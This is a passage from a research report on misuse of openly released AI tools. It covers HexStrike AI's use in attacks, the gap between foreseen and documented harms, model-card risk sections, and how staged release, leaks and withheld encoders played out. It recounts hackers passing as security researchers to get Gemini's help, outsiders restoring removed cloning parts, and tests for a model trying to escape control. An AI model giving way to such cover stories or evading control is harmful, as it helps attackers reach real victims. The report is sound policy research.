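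### HexStrike AI

HexStrike AI is an open-source framework that lets a language model operate security tools. Its stated purpose is security testing, in which professionals attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The same actions are a crime without that permission, so the tool's misuse could be predicted from its stated purpose, which is unusual among the tools in this record.

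Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reports that people on dark-web forums were discussing how to use HexStrike AI in attacks within hours of its release. According to SC Media, they wanted to use it against flaws, made public the week before, in Citrix NetScaler, a widely used network product. Some claimed that it made their attacks much faster, and some offered access to hacked systems for sale. But they may have been exaggerating, and Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* noted that nobody had confirmed a direct link between HexStrike AI and the Citrix break-ins.

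Better evidence came in February 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT31, a hacking group based in China, had tried HexStrike AI with Gemini while looking for weaknesses in specific American targets. The hackers used HexStrike's stated purpose as a cover story, telling Gemini, "I'm a security researcher who is trialling out the hexstrike MCP tooling." Google disabled their accounts.

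The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked group using HexStrike AI against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The framework tracked possible targets and switched between scanning tools with little human help. Its open release mattered here because the attackers could run and connect it as they pleased. The language model did not have to be open, since APT31 had used a closed one.

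### The record for each release

| Tool | Stated purpose | Misuse warned of | Misuse documented | Time to misuse | Who adapted it | Restriction tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (2021) | Generating text; extracting features of English | None: offensive text only as an accident | Hateful posts by GPT-4chan; WormGPT, by its maker's account | About a year | Kilcher; criminals | None known |
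| GPT-4chan (2022) | Research | Hate speech; real-world use without limits | More than 30,000 posts by its developer's bots | None: the bots came first | Kilcher | Restricted access, then removal |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) | Writing and fixing code | None known | Commands for LameHug | Months | Nobody | None known |
| HexStrike AI (2025) | Security testing | Implied by the purpose | Use against companies in East Asia | Months; criminals discussed it within hours | Hacking groups | Google disabled some users' Gemini accounts |

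The verdict for GPT-J is *missed* for both hate speech and crime, because its developers described offensive text only as something that might happen by mistake. The verdict for Qwen2.5-Coder is also *missed*, unless an earlier warning from Alibaba comes to light. The verdict for GPT-4chan is *foreseen*.

### Feared and documented harms

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out the case against releasing the most capable future models. They were most worried that such models would help people make biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure, but they also considered mass disinformation and surveillance. They thought the models of the time were arguably not yet dangerous enough to cause the most extreme harms, and listed scams and child sexual abuse material among the misuses already possible.

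Disinformation was an older fear, and one of OpenAI's reasons for initially withholding GPT-2 in 2019. In both of its 2026 reports, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI to write and translate material. They had asked Google's models for articles and other content, but the group had not found that content in circulation and said the attempts had not given them any breakthrough. The May report does connect a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, with videos that probably used cloned voices of real journalists. This is a documented case of AI-assisted disinformation, but it relied on voice imitation rather than mass-produced text.

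Google can see what people ask Gemini, but not what they ask an open model on their own computers. It could easily miss a small propaganda campaign that used one. A campaign that changed many people's minds would be harder to miss, because propaganda has to reach the public to work. The evidence suggests that language models had not transformed political disinformation by May 2026, though propagandists may well be using open models unnoticed.

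The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. None of the ten functions that Lin and colleagues counted involves them, but the survey covers only what people share openly, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to upload a model tagged for that purpose. It is too early to call the warning a false alarm, particularly as Seger and colleagues were writing about models that did not yet exist.

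The fear of AI-assisted hacking has become more realistic. In February 2026 Google had seen no breakthrough by state-backed hackers. In May it reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attack bypassed the second step of a two-step login but still required a valid password. The criminals had planned to use it widely, and Google may have stopped them by alerting the maker. Google doubted they had used Gemini but did not identify the model, so the case can't be attributed to either open or closed models.

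Fraud using language models is also well documented, but little of the evidence concerns open models. Google can read the requests sent to Gemini, so it was able to describe how Iranian and North Korean hackers used it to research their targets and prepare convincing approaches to them. As with cloned voices, the published cases therefore over-represent commercial services.

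## How well do developers anticipate misuse overall?

Most developers publish nothing about deliberate misuse, and those who do usually write only a line or two. Researchers have examined nearly 1,900 conference papers and almost half a million model cards. Their results are a better guide to normal practice than the famous cases because they did not select documents based on whether something had gone wrong.

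### When a conference required it

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering good and bad consequences for society. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. They averaged 169 words. In about 10% of papers, the researchers opted out, for instance by writing that the section was "not applicable". The organisers allowed this for very theoretical work.

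Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, grouped the contents of 300 randomly sampled statements into themes. One theme was misuse by malicious actors, but neither they nor Ashurst and colleagues counted how often it came up, so neither study gives the share of authors who named a misuse.

Other counts roughly indicate how many authors anticipated misuse. The word "malicious" appears 113 times in the 1,898 statements, so at most 6% of them contain it. The share that warns of misuse may be higher, since authors can use other words. "Privacy" appears 403 times. In the sample of 300, 19% of statements discussed privacy, though some of those authors claimed to protect it, and 6% discussed effects on the media, mainly fake news and deepfakes. The most common type of impact was efficiency, at 30%.

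Some warnings were much more specific than others. One group wrote that malicious actors could use its technology for fake news, impersonation and deceit. Another wrote that any reinforcement learning method (one that trains a system by trial and error) might have military uses, and added, "Our work is no exception." Because the second warning applies to the whole field, readers learn nothing from it about that paper.

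A third group argued that its method only improved on existing ones, and so was "unlikely to facilitate misuse of technology which is already available to anyone". DeepNude's maker had made a similar argument about Photoshop. But a tool that makes an old job faster and easier can attract many more people who want to misuse it. Hong and colleagues, who were working on image generation, recognized this two years before DreamBooth let people add almost anyone's face to Stable Diffusion. They wrote that easier tools could "lower the technical entry barrier to misusers", and gave harmful deepfakes as an example.

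About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, but often this was a whole field, such as healthcare, or other researchers. Only 10% mentioned when the effects might occur, and these rarely went beyond distinguishing immediate from long-term effects.

The authors had little incentive to write better statements. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and the official guidance was limited. Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey in which the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half spent less than one. Nanayakkara and colleagues infer that most authors wrote it near the end of the project, when it was too late to change the research. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and discussed potential misuse in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly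 on this kind of analysis.

### When nobody requires it

The risk section of a Hugging Face model card is optional, and most developers leave it blank. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) examined every model card on the site in July 2024.

| Model cards | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a section on risks, limitations or misuse | 64,116 | 14% |
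| With real information in that section | 9,668 | 2% |
| With information not copied from another card | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Most of the empty sections still contained the template's request for the developer to describe the risks. Copying the parent model's section is sometimes reasonable, since a slightly altered model may have the same risks. But a developer who does this adds nothing about the effects of the change.

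*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gives a much better impression, reporting that roughly 60% of 100 Hugging Face model cards listed out-of-scope uses. The 100 cards were probably better than average, since more than 90% of them covered the model's design, test results and computing needs. Out-of-scope uses also include innocent mistakes, so some of the cards that listed them may not have mentioned deliberate misuse.

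*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* draws on 2,347 model cards and READMEs from popular projects on GitHub and Hugging Face. The researchers used keywords to find documents that discussed ethics, removed near-duplicates, and analysed the remaining 265. Of these, 21% discussed malicious use. The share among all 2,347 must be lower, since the researchers had already excluded documents that did not mention ethics.

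*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* also breaks down the 82 mentions of malicious use. About 63% concerned harmful or offensive content, 18% disinformation and propaganda, and 11% violations of privacy. "Harmful or offensive content" could mean a racist joke, a death threat or a fake nude of a classmate, so a developer can warn of it without thinking of any particular victim. Most of the mentions were short entries in bulleted lists. The developers of Bark, an audio generator, did more than most by releasing a program to detect Bark's output, which they said would reduce the chances of unintended use.

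Rao and colleagues also compared the risks that developers named with harms in the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports. They used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the cards, including duplicates, and sort them into categories. The model's categories matched human judgement 84% of the time on a sample of 50. They then sorted 869 incidents in a similar way.

| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
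|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and technical limits | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. Academic researchers came closer than developers to matching the share of malicious use among incidents. Malicious use made up 17% of the risks in the published frameworks that Rao and colleagues examined.

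The gap between 4% and 22% doesn't mean that developers missed four-fifths of all misuse. Many of the incidents involved commercial products, and one involved a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. News outlets may also be more likely to report a deepfake scam than a technical failure. Most models on Hugging Face would be of little use for fraud, and the developer of a program that sorts film reviews has no reason to warn of it. A fairer test would check whether each misused model's own card warned of that misuse.

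Still, 4% of 37,401 is only about 1,500 mentions, so at most about 0.3% of all cards contain one. Some of the mentions were also too vague to be useful. The card for one text-to-video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which describes what the model does but not how someone could misuse it, such as by using a realistic face to cheat a stranger out of money.

The share of risk mentions that concerned malicious use quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, while the share of cards with any risk section fell from 17% to 14%. A growing minority of developers seem to be thinking about misuse, but most newcomers leave out the risk section.

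Some developers could probably anticipate misuse better if they were prompted to consider it. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool, built by several of the same researchers, that suggests risks for a model card. Developers who helped design it admitted that they usually concentrated on the technical parts of a card and often overlooked the risks. They found the tool's suggestions enlightening. They may have been polite to the researchers, but their account fits the blank templates.

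### Uses close to the developers' own work

Even experts can overlook a misuse closely related to their daily work. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, used AI to look for new medicines. After the organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland invited it to talk about how others might misuse such technology, its researchers tried a thought experiment and found that their own model could propose toxic molecules. "The thought had never previously struck us," wrote Urbina and colleagues (2022), as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*.

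These researchers knew a great deal about toxicity because drug developers have to rule out poisonous compounds, but they had never imagined that anyone might want a compound to be poisonous. Nobody is known to have misused their model, so the example shows only that experts overlooked a possible misuse.

They also found the problem soon after the arms-control specialists asked them about one kind of misuse in one field. NeurIPS, by contrast, asked thousands of authors about effects on society in general and often received general answers. This suggests that some warnings are missing because nobody asked for them, though one company's experience can't prove that specific questions work better.

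Computer-vision research develops programs that interpret images, and surveillance was often part of it from the start. A press release from the journal *Nature* (2025) summarises *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, by Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, who analysed more than 19,000 papers from a leading conference, published between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The number of papers contributing to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people.

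The papers' vocabulary makes this easy to miss. Researchers often referred to people as "objects", so a paper on "object detection" might describe a way to find and follow people in a street. Myra Cheng, who co-wrote the study, said in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this wording makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. Kalluri said that using "object" to mean a human had not always been the default.

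These figures measure potential surveillance rather than misuse. A driverless car has to detect pedestrians, and a company can patent a camera system it never builds. The number of papers may also have risen partly because the field grew. But when a method extracts data about people, its authors can easily foresee that someone might use it for surveillance. Some authors may never have considered this, and others may have preferred not to mention it.

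Interviews can help separate developers who didn't think of a misuse from those who kept quiet about it. The volunteers interviewed by Widder and colleagues, for example, expected pornographic uses whatever their project's manifesto said. Maria Pawelec has since asked professional developers of deepfake technology how aware they were of its effects and what role ethics played in their daily work, according to the University of Tübingen's *Decent deepfakes?* (2024). Professionals have customers and a company's name to protect, so volunteers' answers may be a poor guide to theirs.

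### Twenty releases compared

The surveys show that most developers don't write about misuse. The surveys don't measure how accurately the rest predict it, but the twenty releases in the earlier tables allow a rough check. A plausible hypothesis is that developers usually name the right kind of harm but don't foresee who the victims will be, how widespread the harm will be, or who will later make the tool easy to use.

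| Release | Specific misuse named at release | Misuse documented | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit face-swap code (2017) | None known | NCII of celebrities, then of private people | Harm was the purpose |
| faceswap | None in an early README | "Unethical and disreputable" uses | Missed |
| DeepFaceLab (2018) | None known | NCII | Missed |
| DeepNude (2019) | None in public | Fake nudes | Harm was the purpose |
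| Real-Time-Voice-Cloning (2019) | None in the README's opening | Open | Open |
| GPT-J (2021) | None | Hateful posts; WormGPT, by its maker's account | Missed |
| Tortoise TTS (2022) | None: misuse in general | Open | Open |
| GPT-4chan (2022) | Hate speech | Hateful posts by its developer's bots | Foreseen |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (2022) | Impersonation; unwanted sexual content | NCII and CSAM | NCII: right harm, wrong victim. CSAM: missed |
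| Stable Diffusion 2.x (2022) | Sexual images of children | Open | Open |
| so-vits-svc (2023) | Use on real people's voices | Unauthorised songs | Foreseen |
| RVC (2023) | None | Unauthorised songs | Missed |
| roop (2023) | Nudity; faces used without consent | A "problematic video", content undisclosed | Open; perhaps right harm, wrong route |
| Deep-Live-Cam (2023) | Nudity; unlabelled fakes | Open | Open |
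| Stable Video Diffusion (2023) | NCII, perhaps added later | NCII inferred | Open |
| VoiceCraft (2024) | Crime using cloned voices | Open | Open |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) | None known | Commands for LameHug | Missed |
| VibeVoice (2025) | Impersonation, fraud, disinformation | "Widespread misuse", kind undisclosed | Open |
| Wan 2.x (2025) | None | NCII inferred | Open |
| HexStrike AI (2025) | None, but implied by its purpose | Use against companies in East Asia | Implied, not named |

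The evidence gives little support to the first part of the hypothesis. Eleven of the releases have documented misuse clear enough to judge. Two of these, the Reddit code and DeepNude, were intended for the harmful use. Developers named at least roughly the right kind of harm for only three of the other nine: GPT-4chan, so-vits-svc and Stable Diffusion 1.x. The GPT-4chan warning barely counts as a prediction, because its developer, Yannic Kilcher, had already run bots that posted the hate speech he warned about.

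The table gives more support to the idea that developers miss victims. For example, Stable Diffusion's developers overlooked the person in the picture, but so-vits-svc's developers correctly identified real people as the ones at risk.

None of these developers is known to have published an estimate of how many people might misuse their tool. DeepNude's maker came closest when he mentioned 500,000 users, but he was withdrawing the app by then. Developers can't easily predict such a number before release, but they could at least say whether they expect misuse by a few skilled people or by many members of the public.

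The release-day warnings also omit the people who later made misuse easy, such as the forum members behind FakeApp and the owners of undressing websites. But Widder's participants expected someone to publish a fork that removed any filter they added, and Hong and colleagues had warned about easier tools in 2020. Developers may leave such predictions out partly because the standard model card has sections on ethical considerations and intended use, but none on who might repackage the model or how many people might then use it.

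Developers have become more willing to name a misuse. None of the six tools released by 2021 came with a specific public warning that is still on record, but at least eight of the fourteen released since then did, though some of those developers may have added their warnings after release. This fits the rise Rao and colleagues found in model cards. Later developers also had more scandals to learn from and more warnings to copy. Even so, the makers of video generators wrote almost nothing about NCII in their technical reports.

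The evidence suggests that many developers don't name any misuse, and that those who do tend to name a broad kind of harm without saying how many people it might affect or who might make it easier.

### The tools missing from the table

The table contains no *false alarm*, mostly because its cases are tools that people had misused or that journalists and researchers had worried about. If a developer warned of fraud in 2019 and nobody ever used or discussed the tool, the tool would not be in the table. Without such harmless tools, we can't calculate how often a warning comes true, or whether a tool with a warning is riskier than one without.

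The figure of three out of nine is sensitive to single classifications, since counting HexStrike AI's stated purpose as a warning would raise it from 33% to 44%. It also gives every release equal weight, although Stable Diffusion 1.x has harmed far more people than a prank on 4chan.

Famous cases of misuse may make developers look worse at foresight than they are. If a developer foresees a misuse and prevents it, by leaving out a component or not releasing the model, there is no scandal to report. For example, Microsoft released its real-time voice model without the part that encodes a new voice. This could turn out to have prevented misuse, but it would probably get less attention than the withdrawal that came before it.

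A better study would take every model released in a given month, save its card before anyone could edit it, and look for misuse several years later. The cards that Rao and colleagues collected in July 2024 could be the starting point. Finding the misuse would be much harder than collecting the cards, because a woman who receives a fake nude of herself seldom knows which model made it, and a newspaper is unlikely to find out.

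## Did staged or withheld release change outcomes?

Staged release kept some important models from the public for a week to about six months, but nobody has shown that it reduced misuse. In a staged release, a developer opens a model in steps, giving it to a few users or publishing smaller versions first. The delay ends early if the weights leak or somebody else publishes a tool that works as well. The delay achieves little unless someone uses the time, for instance to build a detector or fix the model.

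Suppose a company plans to hold a model back for nine months, but an equally capable one becomes available after six. The company has then delayed misuse by six months at most, and defenders who needed eight months to prepare won't be ready.

### Marginal risk

The value of a delay also depends on the release's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing this risk. The assessor identifies the threat and who is likely to carry it out, estimates how much of that harm already exists, and examines how well current defences handle it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models increase the harm, considers how easily society could defend itself against the increase, and states what remains uncertain.

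Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models for two threats. They rated it as low for finding flaws in software, because automated tools already existed, defenders could use the same tools, and they knew of no attacker who had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. They rated it as considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Photoshop had existed for decades, but a fine-tuned open model let people with no skill make sexual pictures of a particular person, and it could run on a laptop. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some steps of the assessment.

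These ratings can go out of date. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, notes that in April 2026 Anthropic reported a large advance in finding software flaws. Anthropic said its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm an open model will do, because people may later fine-tune away its safeguards.

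### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The best-documented staged release is that of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but published only a much smaller version. It warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, automate abuse on social media, and produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI expected that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped that withholding it would give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

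| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and publishes a version with 124 million weights |
| May | OpenAI publishes a version with 355 million weights and shares two larger ones with partners |
| August | OpenAI publishes a version with 774 million weights |
| 22 August | A group at Brown University publishes a replica of the full model, which has 1.5 billion weights |
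| 5 November | OpenAI publishes the full model |

Staged release delayed public access to a model of this size by 189 days, until a replica became available. OpenAI released its own model 75 days later (Synced, 2019), but by then anyone who wanted such a model could use the replica.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had been able to replicate GPT-2. Google provided the cloud computing, worth about $50,000. The students adapted published code from Grover, a text generator whose developers, like OpenAI, had withheld their largest version.

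The replica scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard tests the students tried. But another student who replicated GPT-2 in 2019 found the result "significantly worse" than the original, according to *Addendum*.

The 189-day figure applies to the general public. OpenAI said in its six-month review that it had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 privately. A government with its own engineers might have waited much less than six months, or not at all.

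OpenAI and its partners used the time between releases to study GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. In its final report, OpenAI gave the average scores as 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the previous version, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. OpenAI was assessing marginal risk, with the previous stage as the baseline.

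Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacism and jihadism. They demonstrated this possible misuse before anyone was known to have attempted it, and OpenAI still published the full model.

The main technical defence was not ready. In August, OpenAI had written that a detector of machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate for everyday use. In November, its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then on a website with 10,000 human comments and 100 fake ones, it would catch 95 fakes and wrongly flag 500 human comments. OpenAI acknowledged that the detector was not good enough to use alone, and that publishing it would help people evade it.

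### What "no strong evidence of misuse" could mean

On the day it released the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The full model had only just come out, so this finding was about the smaller versions and perhaps the Brown replica, and could not show that the largest version was safe to publish.

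GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI said in February that a user typically needed a few tries to get a good passage, and it expected more misuse once such models improved.

Spammers also had simpler methods. In 2017, the American telecoms regulator received 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* cites an analysis that traced more than 21 million of them to simple programs that swapped words and phrases.

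Another possibility is that people misused GPT-2 without anyone noticing. In October 2019, Weiss used the smallest version to write comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. Over four days, his bot submitted 1,001 comments to a federal website, 55% of the total, before he stopped it and withdrew them. He then asked 108 people to tell a sample of the bot's comments from the others. They classified the bot's comments correctly 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing.

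The model Weiss used had been public since February, so withholding the larger versions did not prevent his experiment. The experiment also helps identify GPT-2's marginal risk. People could already flood a government website with fake comments, but analysts could spot those fakes by their repeated phrases. GPT-2 made fakes much harder to spot. A simple test to block bots from submitting comments might still have worked, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the text.

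The staged release may also have helped by keeping the best version from casual users while OpenAI publicised the danger. But its effect can't be separated from the other explanations, because no one knows how much misuse would have occurred without it.

The abuse that OpenAI predicted eventually happened with another developer's model, which OpenAI could not control by staging the release of GPT-2. In 2022, Yannic Kilcher ran bots on 4chan using a version of EleutherAI's GPT-J.

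### Early access that leaked

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, mainly by model size, and shared the full weights with only a few partners during the first months. Meta and Stability AI instead gave the full weights to a much wider group of researchers and relied on them not to pass the files on.

Meta began taking requests from researchers for access to LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Applicants had to agree to non-commercial terms. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that someone posted the model on 4chan seven days later, on 3 March. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed requests to remove them. Those requests could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

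Meta did not stop sharing models with researchers after the leak, Fortune (2023) reported at the time. Llama later became one of the two most popular bases for "uncensored" variants, but this can't be attributed to the leak because Meta published the weights of later versions itself.

Stability AI's delay with Stable Diffusion was almost as short. The company first offered the image generator on its own servers, then made the weights available to selected researchers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version came out. The same paper estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) dates the public release to 22 August 2022.

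Stability AI had plenty of opportunity to learn from early users. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reports that more than 10,000 testers were creating 1.7 million images a day. When Stability AI published the model, it wrote that it had used data from these tests to prepare the release. It added a safety filter and a licence with rules on use, and the public version had slightly more training than the researchers' version.

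The early phase led to changes before full release, but they did little for the people most at risk, because users could remove the filter and it protected viewers rather than the people pictured. A longer trial would have given Stability AI more time to notice requests for fake nudes of celebrities. The company might still have missed the danger to private people, because programmers did not adapt DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new face, to Stable Diffusion until September.

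The case for delaying release was stronger for Stable Diffusion than for GPT-2. The image generators that people could download before August 2022, such as DALL-E Mini, were much cruder, so releasing Stable Diffusion added more risk, and a rival was less likely to make a delay pointless by releasing a similar model. But Stability AI planned a much shorter delay than OpenAI had for GPT-2, and a leak of the model weights shortened it further.

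### Voice models held back

In January 2023, Microsoft announced VALL-E, which could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Meta announced a similar model, Voicebox, that June. Both companies mentioned the risk of misuse and withheld the models.

Open voice cloners kept improving while Microsoft withheld VALL-E. VoiceCraft came out in 2024, and by January 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team had openly released a model that its developers said could clone a voice from three seconds of audio (Willison, *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*). Withholding VALL-E therefore delayed open access to comparable technology by at most three years, and probably less. Outsiders can't download VALL-E to compare it with open models, so they can't establish exactly when one caught up. Microsoft itself published an open cloner, VibeVoice, in 2025, but soon withdrew the code.

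Some developers publish a voice model but withhold the part needed for cloning. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, did this with MegaTTS 3 on 22 March 2025 (PyPI, *MegaTTS 3*, 2025). In the model card, ByteDance said it had left out this part, the encoder, "for security issues". Researchers could submit recordings of up to 24 seconds, and if ByteDance judged them safe, it would send back the numerical description that the model needed.

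An outside programmer then supplied a replacement encoder, which anyone can use on Hugging Face's *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning* web page by uploading a recording and typing some text. The missing encoder had been an obstacle for most people until one person with the right skills removed it for everyone. Microsoft relied on the same kind of obstacle when it left the encoder out of its real-time VibeVoice model.

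In July 2025, Kyutai, a French research laboratory, published a speech model without its voice-cloning ability "to prevent abuse" and offered a library of several hundred voices instead. It dropped this restriction the following January, when it released a smaller model that runs on an ordinary processor. According to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*, users who run this model locally can clone "any audio sample".

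Kyutai put the new model's cloning weights behind an access gate. A group called OpenEnsemble reposted them without the gate, as the licence allowed, and told users they still needed the speaker's consent. When people can copy a model, an access gate slows down only those who don't find an ungated copy.

### Open-weight releases in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI postponed the release of its next open-weight language model in July 2025. Analytics Insight quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company needed time to run more safety tests and look at "high-risk" areas. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August. Unlike GPT-2's staged release, this postponement gave the public no smaller version to try in the meantime.

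Thinking Machines came closer to a staged release with Inkling, an open-weight model from 2026. Before publication, it gave four outside organisations access to test for misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons or hacking, and attempts by the model to escape control. The company also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, since anyone with the weights could do the same.

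Neither the testers nor the company found that Inkling would add much danger beyond that of existing open models. Thinking Machines doesn't report changing the model because of the early tests, so this isn't an example of staging making a release safer. The testers may have found nothing serious enough to fix, in which case the early phase still provided useful reassurance.

Comparing each new model with the best open models already available can miss a gradual increase in risk. Suppose each model is 5% more useful to attackers than the last. Every developer could truthfully say that their release added little, but after fifteen releases the newest model would be about twice as useful to attackers as the original. Thinking Machines partly addresses this by also considering whether Inkling made existing dangers easier to exploit. Using a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do two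 years earlier, would show the accumulated change.

### Arguments for and against staging

Staged release makes most sense when defenders can use early access for something specific. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their systems before the model reached the public. Thinking Machines wants open-weight developers to adopt this approach by first offering a model only on their own servers, where they can monitor for abuse and revoke access, and then widening access as the evidence allows. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety.

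Withholding a model leaves a short but useful period to prepare before open models catch up. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. The 189 days OpenAI had before GPT-2 was replicated in 2019 fall within that range, although a single replication and an estimated gap in 2026 are different measurements. In four months, a software company can fix many flaws, but a legislature is unlikely to pass a law on fake nudes.

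Staging might also deter casual misusers. A teenager who wants to embarrass a classmate may lose interest if using the tool means applying for access or finding an encoder that wasn't released. This benefit lasts only until someone else builds a website with an upload box.

The developer also decides who gets access first and has reasons to favour friends, customers and large institutions. Governments can influence that choice too. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its best models. Such restrictions may keep a hacking tool from a hostile state, but they also leave defenders in other countries without it.

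Limited access can also weaken outside scrutiny. Auditors may hesitate to publish embarrassing results if the developer can end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose the early users, which would reduce this pressure. Other researchers need the weights themselves. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that withholding large language models also withheld a defence against machine-written text, because the models were the best available means of detecting it.

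Some supporters of GPT-2's staged release valued it mainly as practice. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Their argument can hold even if GPT-2 wasn't dangerous, but only if later developers learn from the example. A few years later, Meta and Stability AI distributed complete weights and lost control of them within days.

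The dates of leaks and replications are good evidence of how long a restriction lasted.

| Release | What the developer held back | What ended the restriction | Time bought | Known change before full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | The largest version | Replica by students | 189 days | None |
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Weights, except for researchers | Leak | 12 days | Filter, licence and slightly more training |
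| LLaMA (2023) | Weights, except for approved researchers | Leak | 7 days | None |
| MegaTTS 3 (2025) | Encoder | An outsider's encoder | Unknown | None |
| Kyutai's speech model (2025) | Voice cloning | Kyutai's next model | About six months | None |

These dates can't show how much misuse the restrictions prevented. Comparing staged models with unstaged ones wouldn't show this either. Developers are more likely to stage the models that worry them most, so staged models could be misused more than unstaged ones even if staging reduced their misuse.

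Developers could produce better evidence by publishing counts of abusive requests from the hosted phase of a release. Researchers could then look for the same kinds of misuse after the weights were released, and check whether defences built in between had stopped any of it. Stability AI's testers were making 1.7 million images a day before the public release, so the company had enough data to produce such counts.

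## Did licences and hosting rules change outcomes?

Hosting rules made some abusive tools harder to find, but there is little evidence that licences stopped anyone who intended harm. A licence sets the terms on which other people may copy and use a developer's work. A hosting platform has its own rules and can delete a file even if the file's licence allows any use.

### From any use to named bans

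| Kind of licence | Examples | What it permits | Does it forbid a fake nude of a classmate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | MIT, Apache, GPL | Everything, though anyone who publishes a modified GPL program must keep the GPL | No |
| Non-commercial | InsightFace's face model | Research that makes no money | Yes, along with everything else outside research |
| Behavioural-use | RAIL, Meta's Llama terms | Everything except the uses it names | Usually, under a ban on harassment |

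Non-commercial terms are a poor safeguard against abuse because they restrict commercial use rather than harmful use. Roop and Deep-Live-Cam use a model from InsightFace, and a teenager breaks that model's terms whether he uses it to make a fake nude or to put his own face on a film hero.

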